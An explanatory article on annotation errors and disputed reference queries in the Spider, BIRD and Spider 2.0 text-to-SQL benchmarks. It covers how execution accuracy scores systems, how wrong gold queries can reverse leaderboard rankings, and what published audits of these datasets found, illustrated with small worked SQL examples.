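# Wrong and disputed reference queries in text-to-SQL benchmarks

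## How a text-to-SQL benchmark scores an answer

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language most databases use. Systems that do this let people who don't know SQL get answers from hospital records or company accounts. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions, each paired with a query written by a person. The scoring program treats this query, called the gold query, as the right answer. A system scores a point when its query returns the same result as the gold query. Some developers also train models on this comparison, rewarding every match.

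Three of the best-known benchmarks, Spider (2018), BIRD (2023) and Spider 2.0 (2024), contain gold queries that are wrong or that fit only one of several reasonable readings of the question. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found errors in more than half of the examples they checked from BIRD and Spider 2.0. How such errors affect a score depends on the scoring method, as a very small database can show.

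### Tables, queries and joins

A relational database stores data in tables, with a row for each thing and a column for each property. Here is an invented database with two tables, one of stadiums and one of concerts.

| stadium: id | name | city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northgate | Leeds |
| 2 | Riverside | York |
| 3 | Old Park | Leeds |

| concert: id | stadium_id | year |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 2023 |
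| 102 | 1 | 2024 |
| 103 | 1 | 2024 |
| 104 | 2 | 2024 |

The concert table identifies each stadium only by number, not by name or city. A question about both cities and concerts therefore needs a join, which puts each concert next to the stadium with the matching number. The joined table has four rows, one per concert. Northgate appears in three of them and Old Park in none.

Now take the question "How many stadiums in Leeds held a concert in 2024?" A correct query is:

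```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT stadium.id)
FROM stadium JOIN concert ON concert.stadium_id = stadium.id
WHERE stadium.city = 'Leeds' AND concert.year = 2024
```

The second line makes the join. The third keeps only the rows for Leeds in 2024, which are concerts 102 and 103, both at Northgate. The first line counts the different stadium numbers among those rows and returns 1. Without the word DISTINCT, the database would count the rows themselves and return 2, which is the number of concerts. That query would still run without an error message, and 2 is a plausible number of stadiums.

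### The parts of an example and the people who wrote them

An example in BIRD consists of a question, evidence, a schema, a database and a gold query. The schema is the list of tables and columns, and BIRD adds files that spell out abbreviated column names and explain coded values. The evidence is a short piece of outside knowledge. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) describes a question about loans that can't be answered without knowing that only accounts of the type "OWNER" are eligible. An annotation error is a fault in any of the parts that people wrote, so an example can be faulty even if its gold query is correct, for instance because the evidence contains a wrong formula or the question is too vague.

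Spider (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) has no evidence notes. Eleven computer science students spent about 1,000 hours on the dataset, with instructions to leave out vague questions and any that need knowledge from outside the database. They could ask about the university class with the most students, for example, but not the "most popular" class, because popularity could mean ratings or enrolment. For each database, students proficient in SQL wrote 20 to 50 questions together with their queries. A different annotator checked the queries, native English speakers corrected the questions and paraphrased some of them, and the most experienced annotator settled any remaining doubts.

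For BIRD, Li and colleagues had eleven native English speakers write the questions and a separate group of data engineers and database students write the SQL. To join the SQL group, candidates had to get at least nine out of ten trial questions right. The procedure was double-blind, meaning that two annotators wrote a query for the same question without discussing it. If the two queries returned identical results, the pair was accepted. If not, the annotators reviewed them with experts until they reached a consensus. The experts then chose the better query as gold and rechecked every finished example, including whether the evidence was sufficient to arrive at the query.

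Li and colleagues argue that two skilled annotators will rarely produce the same wrong result on a large database. This is convincing for slips. In an examination on the test questions, the SQL annotators' first attempts matched the eventual gold results 92.96% of the time. If the other 7% were independent slips, both members of a pair would slip on about one question in 200, and even then they would often get different wrong results. But the argument does not cover shared misunderstandings. Both annotators worked from the same question and column descriptions, so a misleading description can lead them to the same wrong result, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. The error rates that auditors later measured are many times one in 200, which suggests that shared misunderstandings, or a stricter definition of error, explain more of them than slips do. Li and colleagues write in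 the dataset's documentation that a complex dataset free of errors is virtually impossible, and they invite users to report any they find.

*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) moved the task closer to the work of a company's data analysts. Its databases have hundreds of columns and use several dialects of SQL, and a system has to search project code and documentation, often writing several queries before it has an answer. Two simpler versions with 547 questions each, Spider 2.0-lite and Spider 2.0-Snow, keep the older format, in which a system receives a question and returns a query. Spider 2.0-Snow runs entirely on the cloud database Snowflake. Eight of the paper's authors wrote the examples, starting from queries they had collected from tutorials, forums and real projects, and at least three annotators reviewed each one. The first reviewers found errors in 45% of the examples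 and the second round found errors in 5%. The team corrected them all.

| | Spider | BIRD | Spider 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions or tasks | 10,181 | 12,751 | 632 |
| Databases | 200 | 95 | 213 |
| Average columns per database | 27 | 54 | 744 |
| Average length of a gold query, in tokens | 19 | 31 | 148 |

BIRD has a training set of 9,428 examples, a public development set of 1,534 and a hidden test set of 1,789, so outsiders can audit only the training and development sets.

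### Execution accuracy

Comparing the text of two queries is too strict a test, since SQL allows many wordings of the same request. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, examined Spider's original measure, which compared queries clause by clause, and found that it rejected correct queries at a rate of 2.5% on average across 21 submissions and 8.1% in the worst case. The ideal test would be whether two queries agree on every possible database, but no program can decide that in general. The practical compromise is to run both queries on actual data and compare what comes back. Execution accuracy (EX) is the share of questions on which the two results agree:

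$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(V_n = \hat{V}_n)$$

Here N is the number of questions, V is the result of the gold query, V̂ is the result of the system's query, and the indicator is 1 when the two results match and 0 otherwise. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) describes execution accuracy as the dominant measure in the field, but notes that most evaluation programs accept only one gold query per question. Researchers still use execution accuracy to score new systems on Spider 2.0-Snow, as in *FlexSQL* (2026).

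Implementations differ in what they count as "the same". Spider 2.0's scripts ignore columns that are not essential to the answer. BIRD's scoring program compares results as sets of rows, so row order and repeated rows make no difference. Li and colleagues chose this method because their annotators could not agree about DISTINCT. Some thought that a list of cities should name each city once, while others thought it should do so only if the question said "different". Comparing sets makes this disagreement harmless for lists but not for counts. In the Leeds example, the duplicate has already been counted, so the results being compared are 2 and 1, which do not match under any rule for comparing rows.

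### When the gold query is wrong

The gold query can be right or wrong, and so can the system's query, which gives four cases.

| | System's query is right | System's query is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gold query is right | Results match, point earned | Results differ, no point |
| Gold query is wrong | Results differ, no point: a false negative | Point earned if the query repeats the annotator's mistake (a reproduced error), otherwise no point |

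Suppose the annotator of the Leeds question forgot DISTINCT, so that the gold result is 2. A system with the correct query returns 1 and loses the point, which is a false negative. A system that also omits DISTINCT returns 2 and earns the point by repeating the annotator's error. A system that counts every concert in the table returns 4 and gets no point, which is the right score even though the program compared its answer with a wrong number.

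Jin and colleagues found this mistake in BIRD, whose annotators had left DISTINCT out of a count in the gold queries for development questions 1286 and 1302. A system called CHESS answered both questions correctly but was marked wrong. A fine-tuned model called SFT CodeS-15B also left out DISTINCT and was marked correct on both.

A false negative can occur even when the gold query contains no outright error. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (Pourreza and Rafiei, 2023) describes a Spider question about the names of car makers. The database has one column with short names ("Ford") and another with full names ("Ford Motor Company"). The gold query returns the short names. A model returned the full names and failed, while a human judge accepted both. This gold query is disputed, because it is right on one reasonable reading of the question and wrong on another. A mismatch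 therefore has at least three possible explanations, listed in *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025): an ambiguous question, a wrong gold query and a wrong system query. The score treats them all as the system's failure.

A wrong query can return the right result on a particular set of data, as the query without DISTINCT would if Northgate had held only one concert in 2024. Such coincidental matches are a separate fault and occur even when the gold query is right.

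### How wrong gold queries can reverse a ranking

The effect on a score takes one line of algebra. Let e be the share of examples on which the gold result is wrong. Let a be a system's accuracy on the examples where gold is right, and m the rate at which its results match the wrong gold results on the others. Then

$$\text{observed EX} = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

The first term is the credit for correct answers, and the second is the credit for wrong ones. Neither term includes correct answers to the flawed examples, because the scoring program gives them no points.

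If 30% of the examples have flawed gold queries (e = 0.3), a system that is weaker on the sound examples can still score higher. System A is right on 90% of the sound examples and matches the wrong result on 10% of the flawed ones, so it scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. System B is right on only 80% of the sound examples but matches the wrong result on 50% of the flawed ones, so it scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71.

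| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where gold is right (a) | 90% | 80% |
| Rate of matching wrong gold results (m) | 10% | 50% |
| Observed EX | 66% | 71% |
| Share of all questions answered correctly | 90% | at most 71% |

The last row assumes that A is also right on 90% of the flawed examples, the most that its m allows. B needs no such assumption, because it gives the annotator's wrong answer on half of the flawed examples and so can be right on at most the other half. A leaderboard would put B five points ahead of A, even though A is at least 19 points better.

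How many wrong gold queries does a reversal take? A stays ahead as long as its advantage on the sound examples outweighs B's on the flawed ones:

$$(1-e)(a_A - a_B) > e\,(m_B - m_A)$$

With the figures above, the two systems tie at 74% when e = 0.2, and B leads at any higher rate. The order changes because the systems have different values of m. If they matched wrong results equally often, both scores would still be off, but no value of e below 1 would change the order.

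A system that answers every question correctly has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e, or 70% in this example. A system can score higher only by matching some of the wrong reference results. If c is the share of flawed examples that a system answers correctly, its observed score minus its true accuracy is e(m − c). The score is too low if the system has more correct answers than matches to wrong results on the flawed examples, and too high if it has fewer.

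An audit's error rate is not quite the same as e, because only gold queries that return a wrong result on the benchmark's data enter the formula. Auditors also count faults in questions and evidence, and wrong gold queries that still return the right result. If a gold query is disputed, the value of e depends on which reading one takes to be correct.

The same problem occurs in image recognition. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared models on the original labels of test images and on labels corrected by human checkers. On the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, but were less accurate on the corrected labels. The overall rankings held at the error rates they found, about 6% for ImageNet, but a rise of 6% in the prevalence of mislabelled images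 would have put the small model ResNet-18 ahead of the larger ResNet-50. *AlleNoise* (2024), a text classification benchmark with naturally occurring wrong labels, directly measures m, the share of predictions on mislabelled items that match the wrong label. Measuring m requires corrected labels, or corrected gold queries in text-to-SQL, so it can't be calculated from a leaderboard built on the original ones.

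## The 2023 re-evaluation of Spider

In 2023, Pourreza and Rafiei of the University of Alberta read failed queries from part of Spider's public development set to learn how often the benchmark marks correct answers as wrong. For each question that two leading systems had both failed, they judged both systems' queries and the gold query. They found that most of the failed queries from one system, which used GPT-4, were correct, and that a third of the gold queries were wrong. That system did better than the gold queries on these questions, a result they called surprising.

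### The questions both systems failed

The GPT-4 system was DIN-SQL, which prompts the model to split a question into smaller steps, write the query and then check it for mistakes. *DIN-SQL* (2023), by the same two authors, reports 85.3% on Spider's hidden test set, the highest published execution accuracy at the time. The other system, T5-large with PICARD, was a much smaller model fine-tuned on Spider's training examples. Zeng, Parthasarathi and Hakkani-Tur (2022), in *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems*, describe PICARD as a parser that discards invalid SQL as the model generates it. Both systems are now outdated. DIN-SQL reached 55.9% on BIRD's test set, while *SALUS* (2026) puts current leaderboard scores on BIRD above 80%.

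Both systems failed 102 of the 1,034 development questions. Pourreza and Rafiei themselves labelled the queries for these questions without knowing which came from a system and which was gold, and they could build small databases to test the queries. When their labels differed, each wrote an explanation, read the other's and could then change their label. They still disagreed on four questions.

| Query from | Judged correct | Number out of 98 |
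|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL | 81.6% | 80 |
| T5-large with PICARD | 25.5% | 25 |
| Spider (gold) | 67.3% | 66 |

The percentages correspond to whole numbers out of the 98 questions left after the four disagreements. The paper's introduction gives 87% for DIN-SQL, but the results table and the discussion of it both give 81.6%.

All these shares concern failed questions only. The 32 wrong gold queries are a third of the 98 but 3% of the development set, and nobody in this study judged the other 932 questions. One would expect fewer wrong gold queries there, because a wrong gold query makes good systems fail. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GBV-SQL*, found exactly this when they checked the whole development set. They counted 183 flawed examples among the roughly 211 questions that their own system had failed, but only 62 among the 823 or so that it had passed. (They also counted faults in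 questions and databases, so their totals are higher than a count of wrong gold queries would be.)

The table also implies that about half of the sample consists of disputed gold queries, where both the annotator's query and DIN-SQL's were acceptable. DIN-SQL's result differed from the gold result on all 98 questions, and the judges accepted 80 of DIN-SQL's queries and 66 of the gold queries. That is 146 accepted queries for 98 questions, so the judges must have accepted both queries on at least 48 of them.

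Pourreza and Rafiei describe three reasons why a question can have two right answers: ties, columns that fit the same word, and false assumptions about the data.

### Ties

The first of these two queries is a gold query from Spider, and the second is Pourreza and Rafiei's rewriting of it. Both look for the stadium with the highest value in a column called "average":

```sql
SELECT name, capacity FROM stadium
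ORDER BY average DESC LIMIT 1

SELECT name, capacity FROM stadium
WHERE average = (SELECT MAX(average) FROM stadium)
```

The first query sorts the stadiums from highest to lowest and keeps the top row. The second finds the highest value and returns every stadium that has it. If one stadium leads, the results are the same. If two share the lead, the first query returns one and the second returns both, so a scoring program that compares the results finds a mismatch. Even two queries that end in LIMIT 1 can return different stadiums, since SQL does not specify which tied row comes first. A request for the top five has the same problem when the fifth and sixth rows are tied.

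Grouping causes a subtler kind of tie. GROUP BY collapses all rows that share a value, such as the same country, into one. If the query also selects a language and the country has several, the single row can hold only one of them. Oracle and DB2 return an error for such a query. SQLite, the database program that Spider uses, runs it and returns one of the languages. A correct query that lists every language will then fail the comparison with the gold query.

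The rarest case involves queries that combine DISTINCT with ORDER BY. One gold query in Spider's training set selects distinct district names and sorts them by city area. A district with several cities has several areas to sort by, so its place in the list is uncertain.

Pourreza and Rafiei counted these constructions in the development sets of Spider, BIRD and Spider-DK. Spider-DK is a set of 535 examples whose questions need some knowledge of the subject. *Exploring Underexplored Limitations of Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Generalization* (2021) derived it from Spider's development set.

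| Gold queries open to ties | Spider | Spider-DK | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT 1 | 171 | 94 | 255 |
| LIMIT with a higher number | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| GROUP BY with a column left out | 51 | 30 | 20 |
| DISTINCT with ORDER BY | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 234 (23%) | 128 (24%) | 321 (21%) |

A tie could affect about 18% of the queries in the training sets of Spider and BIRD, depending on the data. For most of these queries it does not, as the rewriting experiment below shows.

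Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, showed people tiny databases and asked them to pick the right output for a question. For "Who is the youngest person?" people preferred to see everyone who shared the lowest age, whereas Spider's gold query returns one name. The researchers attribute this to a deliberate choice by Spider's makers, who favoured short, plausible queries that the weak models of the time could learn.

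The question is still open for BIRD. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) includes a BIRD question about the hero with the lowest attribute value. "The hero" suggests one row, but several heroes may be tied. Some newer scoring methods avoid the problem by accepting more than one result. The judging rules in *ROSE* (2026) allow either LIMIT 1 or MAX unless the evidence prescribes MAX or MIN. *Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap* (2026) works out which rows the gold query could have returned at the cut-off and accepts any of them. Other papers repair the training data. One of them, *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026), treats faults in the grading method as a class of annotation error.

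### Columns that fit the same word

Pourreza and Rafiei illustrate the second cause with the question about car makers, which asks for the id and name of each maker with more than three models. The question doesn't indicate whether to use the column with names like "Ford" or the one with names like "Ford Motor Company".

Spider contains ambiguous questions despite rules that should have prevented them. Yu and colleagues required every question to state what information to return, and they replaced abbreviated column names with ordinary words. But a question that asks for a "name" is still ambiguous if the database has two columns of names. The annotator who wrote the question also wrote the query and already knew which column was meant, so they could easily miss the ambiguity.

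Such collisions are easy to produce. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (2023) contains 1,240 examples, including "List the ids of all students" for a database with both roll numbers and admission numbers. In Spider, collisions seem more common than plain mistakes. *SQLoom* (2026) reviewed apparent model errors by hand while building a corrected training set. It found 108 vague questions whose gold query returned a column too many or too few, and 31 gold queries whose logic contradicted the question. In the largest group, 163 cases, the comparison of results had rejected correct predictions.

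Ambiguity may also explain why DIN-SQL scored higher on the test set (85.3%) than on the development set (74.2%). The DIN-SQL paper suggests that the hidden test questions may have been less ambiguous, though this could not be checked.

### False assumptions about the data

A query can also assume something about the database that happens to be true of the current rows, or that isn't true at all. In one of the paper's examples, a question concerns dogs, and one query restricts the search to rows where the pet type is "dog" while the other omits this condition. Both return the same answer on one particular database, but adding a few cats would make their answers differ.

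The other common assumption is that a name identifies one person. Zhong, Snell and colleagues give the example of the request "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets". A plausible but wrong query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns the names on both lists. If Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, the query returns "Alice", although no Alice has both. Pourreza and Rafiei found gold queries in Spider that treat a name column as unique, though no rule in the database guarantees that it is.

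Unlike ties and ambiguous columns, these assumptions usually make a query wrong under any reading of the question. Several Spider gold queries that Zhong and colleagues corrected in their 2022 study were also wrong under any reading. One is meant to find the recording company that was founded earliest, but it returns the company that recorded the earliest-founded orchestra, because the database has no founding dates for companies. Another counts concerts per singer but omits singers who gave none.

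### Why a perfect system would not score 100%

Ties follow a fixed pattern in SQL, so Pourreza and Rafiei could measure their effect by rewriting the gold queries. They changed every LIMIT 1 query to return all tied rows, as in the second stadium query above, and added the missing columns to GROUP BY. They left higher LIMIT values unchanged because those queries were harder to rewrite. Then they scored the revised set against the original, as if a system had submitted it.

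| | Gold queries rewritten | Execution accuracy of the revised set | Queries that no longer matched (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 206 of 1,034 | 92.3% | 80 |
| Spider-DK | 112 of 535 | 95% | 27 |
| BIRD | 252 of 1,534 | 96.87% | 48 |

The last column follows from the other two, since every unchanged query still matches itself. About two in five rewritten queries gave a different result on Spider, and about one in five on BIRD. Pourreza and Rafiei suspect that the rest still matched because the test data contained no ties at those points. Spider's scripts do score the two stadium queries as equivalent. Part of the gap between Spider and BIRD may come from the scoring. For Spider, Pourreza and Rafiei use "execution accuracy" to mean the 2020 method of Zhong and colleagues, which runs each query on a collection of generated databases and so has more chances of encountering a tie.

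A system that understood every question and always returned all tied rows would therefore lose up to eight points on Spider. Some of that loss comes from the rewriting, because adding a column to GROUP BY splits the groups. A count per country, for example, can become a count per country and language. But the experiment leaves out the other two causes. A perfect system would still have to guess whether the annotator wanted "Ford" or "Ford Motor Company", and it would be marked wrong wherever the gold query is wrong.

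A model that has learned from Spider's training examples to write LIMIT 1 can score above 92.3%, because it will match gold queries that a more careful system misses. Pourreza and Rafiei therefore go too far in calling the three accuracies a loose upper bound on what any model can achieve.

In a second experiment, the authors moved the databases and gold queries of all three benchmarks from SQLite to PostgreSQL, which follows the SQL standard more strictly, and recorded which queries failed to run. The experiment produced error counts but no new accuracies. Most of the errors came from harmless differences in dialect. For example, PostgreSQL reads text in double quotation marks as a column name and lacks SQLite's strftime function for dates. But 53 of the 337 errors on Spider and 24 of the 133 on BIRD revealed ambiguous queries. These are the GROUP BY and ORDER BY cases in the earlier table,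 which the authors found through this experiment.

### Did a GPT-4 system beat the gold queries?

DIN-SQL outperformed the gold queries on the 98 questions, by 80 to 66. According to the paper's abstract, the relative performance of the models also changes after re-evaluation, but the paper does not include a recalculated leaderboard. DIN-SQL's lead over the gold queries is the only change in ranking it shows.

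The judges had built DIN-SQL. Hiding the origin of each query removes the most obvious bias, but they may still have recognised their own system's style. Many of the questions can be read in two ways, so slight leniency towards familiar queries could account for some of the 14-question lead. Independent judges would have made the result more convincing.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem. Wherever DIN-SQL passed, its result was the same as the gold result, so the two were right or wrong together, coincidental matches aside. The comparison therefore depends entirely on the questions that DIN-SQL failed. A score of 74.2% on the development set means about 267 failures (fewer if the scoring program ran each query on a single database), but the study included only 102 of them. The other 165 or so were left out because T5 with PICARD had matched the gold query.

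DIN-SQL is more likely to have made a real mistake when it disagrees with a gold query that a separately built system agrees with, so leaving those questions out favours DIN-SQL. To overtake it, the gold queries would need to be right on only 15 more of the 165 questions than DIN-SQL was.

T5, however, had learned from Spider's training examples, and in the judged sample it mishandled ties exactly as often as the gold queries did. On some of the excluded questions, T5 will have repeated an annotator's mistake while DIN-SQL gave the right answer. For DIN-SQL to stay ahead on the whole development set, such cases would have to be nearly as common as its own real mistakes, and Pourreza and Rafiei offer no evidence that they are.

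A 2022 study by Zhong and colleagues avoids this problem because it used a random sample of 240 questions, drawn from half of the development set and balanced across its databases. Two of the researchers answered questions about small test databases to establish what each query should return, and they corrected 61 of the gold queries. Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections. By this standard, which counts a mishandled tie as an error, 75% of the original gold queries were right, with the share falling from 93% on the easiest questions to 50% on the hardest. The resulting error rate of about 25% is a better estimate for Spider as a whole than the 33% from the failed questions. A narrower search found far fewer errors. For *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o look for errors, checked its findings and confirmed 16 previously unreported ones, or 1.55% of the development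 set.

On the same 240 questions, Codex, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4, was right 59% of the time, 16 percentage points below the gold queries. The comparison slightly favours the gold queries, because the authors kept the original query whenever a question was ambiguous. GPT-4 might have done better than Codex, but no one had tested it on an unselected sample when Pourreza and Rafiei made their claim.

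## BIRD's financial database: one wrong join and a changed ranking

Pourreza and Rafiei judged only questions that two systems had failed. In *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues (2024) avoided that selection by checking every development-set question about one of BIRD's databases. They were working with the Swedish bank SEB, so they chose the financial database, which describes a bank's clients, accounts, loans and cards in eight tables. Two of the researchers, both SQL experts, independently examined all 106 questions and their gold queries. They found at least one fault in 52 examples and a wrong gold query in 22. After they corrected those 22 queries and tested four systems again, the leading system fell to joint last.

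### Faults on five databases

To see whether the financial database was typical, the two annotators also checked 20 random questions from each of four other databases. They picked ones that differed in difficulty and in how well DIN-SQL had done on them.

| Database | Any fault | Faulty question | Wrong gold query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 52 of 106 (49%) | 44 (41.5%) | 22 (20.7%) |
| California Schools | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 (25%) | 8 (40%) |
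| Thrombosis Prediction | 8 of 20 (40%) | 3 (15%) | 6 (30%) |
| Toxicology | 7 of 20 (35%) | 6 (30%) | 2 (10%) |
| Superhero | 3 of 20 (15%) | 2 (10%) | 1 (5%) |

The financial database has an unusually high share of badly worded questions, but its rate of wrong gold queries is typical. Across the other four databases, 17 of 80 gold queries (21%) were wrong, almost exactly the financial rate, while only 16 of 80 questions (20%) were faulty. Rates for individual databases are rough, because 8 wrong queries out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 64%.

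DIN-SQL did best on Superhero, which also had the fewest faults, and Wretblad and colleagues suggest that accuracy and faults may be linked. California Schools, whose questions are also simple, fits this idea because DIN-SQL did badly on it and it had the most wrong gold queries. But a confusing database would lead both annotators and models to make mistakes, so the wrong gold queries may not be the cause of the low scores.

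The annotators sorted the faults into six types. Some examples have more than one fault, so the financial total is 72, not 52.

| Type of fault | Financial | Other four | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling or grammar | 23 | 9 | Garbled grammar that hides what the question asks for |
| Wrong gold query | 22 | 17 | Clients matched to other people's accounts |
| Vague question | 17 | 4 | "List all the withdrawals", without saying which columns to return |
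| Capital letters | 7 | 0 | "East" in the question, "east" in the database |
| Misleading synonym | 2 | 0 | "Sum" for the amount of one transaction, which DIN-SQL read as an instruction to add |
| Question doesn't fit the database | 1 | 5 | A question about clients' salaries, which the database does not record |

Wretblad and colleagues argue that faults in the questions are not necessarily bad, because real users also misspell words and ask unclear questions. This is convincing for misspellings, since the gold query is still right and a good system should cope with them. It is less convincing for vague questions, because a system can't ask the user which details of the withdrawals they want.

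Researchers can also disagree about whether a question fits the database. One of the financial questions asks for the accounts of the clients who are youngest and have the highest average salary. Wretblad and colleagues consider it unanswerable, because the database has no salaries for individual clients. Narodytska and Vargaftik (2024), who used the same database in *Lucy*, consider it hard but answerable. They read it as asking which of the youngest clients has the highest average salary (presumably that of the client's district, since the district table has such a column). Judgement calls like this are one reason audits report different error rates.

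### Matching clients to accounts by district

Some gold queries for the financial database match clients with the wrong bank accounts. A client can hold several accounts, and an account can have several clients, such as a parent who owns it and relatives who use it. A separate table called disp, short for "disposition", therefore records which client belongs to which account. The wrong queries instead join the client and account tables on district number, which both tables contain.

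Here is an invented version with three clients. To save a table, each account's loan appears next to the account.

| client: id | gender | district_id |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | 5 |
| 2 | M | 5 |
| 3 | F | 6 |

| account: id | district_id | loan |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 20,000 |
| 12 | 5 | 90,000 |
| 13 | 5 | 50,000 |

| disp: client_id | account_id | type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | OWNER |
| 2 | 12 | OWNER |
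| 3 | 13 | OWNER |

Client 3 belongs to district 6 but has an account in district 5. The question is "Which female client has the largest loan?" The first query below joins on district, and the second joins through the disp table.

```sql
SELECT client.id
FROM client JOIN account ON account.district_id = client.district_id
WHERE client.gender = 'F'
ORDER BY account.loan DESC LIMIT 1

SELECT client.id
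FROM client JOIN disp ON disp.client_id = client.id
            JOIN account ON account.id = disp.account_id
WHERE client.gender = 'F' AND disp.type = 'OWNER'
ORDER BY account.loan DESC LIMIT 1
```

| Join | Pairs of client and account | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| By district | 1–11, 1–12, 1–13, 2–11, 2–12, 2–13 | Client 1, with a loan of 90,000 |
| Through disp | 1–11, 2–12, 3–13 | Client 3, with a loan of 50,000 |

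The district join pairs client 1 with every account in district 5, including client 2's account, which has the 90,000 loan. It also omits client 3, because client 3 is in district 6, which has no accounts. On realistic data, the false pairs far outnumber the true ones. A district with 50 clients and 50 accounts produces 2,500 pairs, of which only about 50 are correct.

BIRD's own version of this question, which Narodytska and Vargaftik quote, asks for the three female clients with the largest loans. Its gold query joins clients to loans by district, which pairs each loan with every woman in its district. It then sorts by loan and keeps three rows. If at least three women live in the district of the largest loan in the sorted list, the gold result is three women from that district, possibly none of whom has a loan.

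Such a query runs without an error and returns ordinary client numbers, so a reviewer who looks only at the output has no reason to suspect it. BIRD's double-blind procedure also helps little if both annotators take the same shortcut.

A third team described the same fault in *Is Table Retrieval a Solved Problem?* (April 2024), explaining that it typically occurs when a query joins two tables on a column that is not unique in either. The team also found a case in Spider, where a query joins votes to telephone area codes by state even though a state can have several codes. They removed such questions from their experiments.

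Language models make this mistake too. Narodytska and Vargaftik built a small database and asked GPT-4 which customers use certain data centres. GPT-4 matched customers with data centres in the same location and ignored the table that records which customers use which data centres. On BIRD's financial database, a model that does this can earn points by reproducing errors in the reference queries.

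### Four systems on three versions of the data

Wretblad and colleagues made two corrected versions of the 106 examples. Both correct the gold queries, and the second also corrects the questions. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 zero-shot, meaning with a single prompt and no worked examples. They also tested DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL, which use a chain of prompts, but only on GPT-3.5 because of cost. All four systems received BIRD's evidence notes.

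| Version of the data | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Original | MAC-SQL slightly ahead of the other three |
| Corrected gold queries | Both zero-shot models ahead, DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL tied for last |
| Corrected gold queries and questions | Zero-shot GPT-4 first, the others close together with DIN-SQL slightly ahead |

Once the gold queries were corrected, zero-shot GPT-3.5 did better than both chained methods. All three use the same model, so this comparison is better evidence about prompting than GPT-4's lead over the chained methods, which tells us little because GPT-4 is a stronger model.

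MAC-SQL's accuracy also fell when the gold queries were corrected. The first two versions differ in only 22 gold queries. If MAC-SQL gave the same answers both times, it must have matched more of the 22 wrong results than of the corrected ones, so its original score was too high.

Wretblad and colleagues do not explain why a chained method would repeat more of the annotators' mistakes than a plain prompt, but there are several plausible reasons. Developers who keep any prompt change that raises their score on the development set will also keep changes that help the system match wrong gold queries. *SEA-SQL* (2024) classes both DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL as few-shot methods, which put worked examples in the prompt, and these examples could pass on annotators' habits. The mistakes could also arise when a chained method selects the relevant parts of the database. A question about clients and accounts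 does not mention dispositions, so the method may drop the disp table, leaving the district number as the obvious column for a join. Nobody has tested any of these explanations on the 22 examples.

Chance could also explain the changed ranking. Each system had a single run on each version, and language models can give different answers to the same prompt. With 106 questions, one question is worth almost a full percentage point, and an accuracy of 40% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Comparing two systems on the same questions is more precise, but not precise enough to rule out chance as the reason for a slight lead. Suppose that exactly one of the two systems is right on each of 20 questions. One system would have to be right on at least 15 of them, a lead of ten questions, before chance became an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level.

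MAC-SQL's lead over DIN-SQL on the original data holds on a larger set of questions. *SEA-SQL* reports that, with GPT-3.5, MAC-SQL scores 50.56% on BIRD's whole development set and DIN-SQL scores 44.92%, a difference of about 87 questions. Those scores rely on the uncorrected gold queries, so they don't show whether MAC-SQL writes more correct queries or matches more wrong ones. The later re-scoring of 16 systems by Jin and colleagues is a better test of how much corrections change a ranking.

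*Bridging Language & Data*, a master's thesis from Linköping University, where Wretblad and two of his co-authors worked, reports a similar reversal. DIN-SQL led on the original data, answering 43 of the 106 questions correctly (40.57%), but a zero-shot model overtook it once the gold queries were corrected. When the questions were corrected too, accuracy rose by 10% to 17% and the gap nearly closed. The thesis also corrects 52 of the 106 examples, so it almost certainly uses the same corrections and is not an independent check.

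The thesis's analysis was based on reading the inputs and outputs of the zero-shot model and DIN-SQL. This makes it easy to notice a wrong gold query when a model disagrees with it, but a reader may miss one when the model repeats the mistake. If the paper's corrections came from this analysis, they could favour those two systems over MAC-SQL, whose answers were not examined in the thesis. Such a bias can't fully explain the changed ranking, because DIN-SQL ended up level with MAC-SQL.

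The test does establish that a slight lead on this database is no basis for preferring one system to another, because 22 gold queries were wrong, far more than the few questions that separated first place from second.

### A second team corrects the gold queries

Narodytska and Vargaftik came across the district join while testing Lucy, a text-to-SQL system they built at VMware Research. In Lucy, a language model picks the tables a question needs, a constraint solver works out how to join them, and the language model then writes a query on the joined table. Under the solver's rules, a table such as district can only add details to the table that refers to it, so the solver can't join clients to accounts through district. Lucy should therefore avoid the annotators' mistake, but it would lose points for correct answers when scored against the original gold queries.

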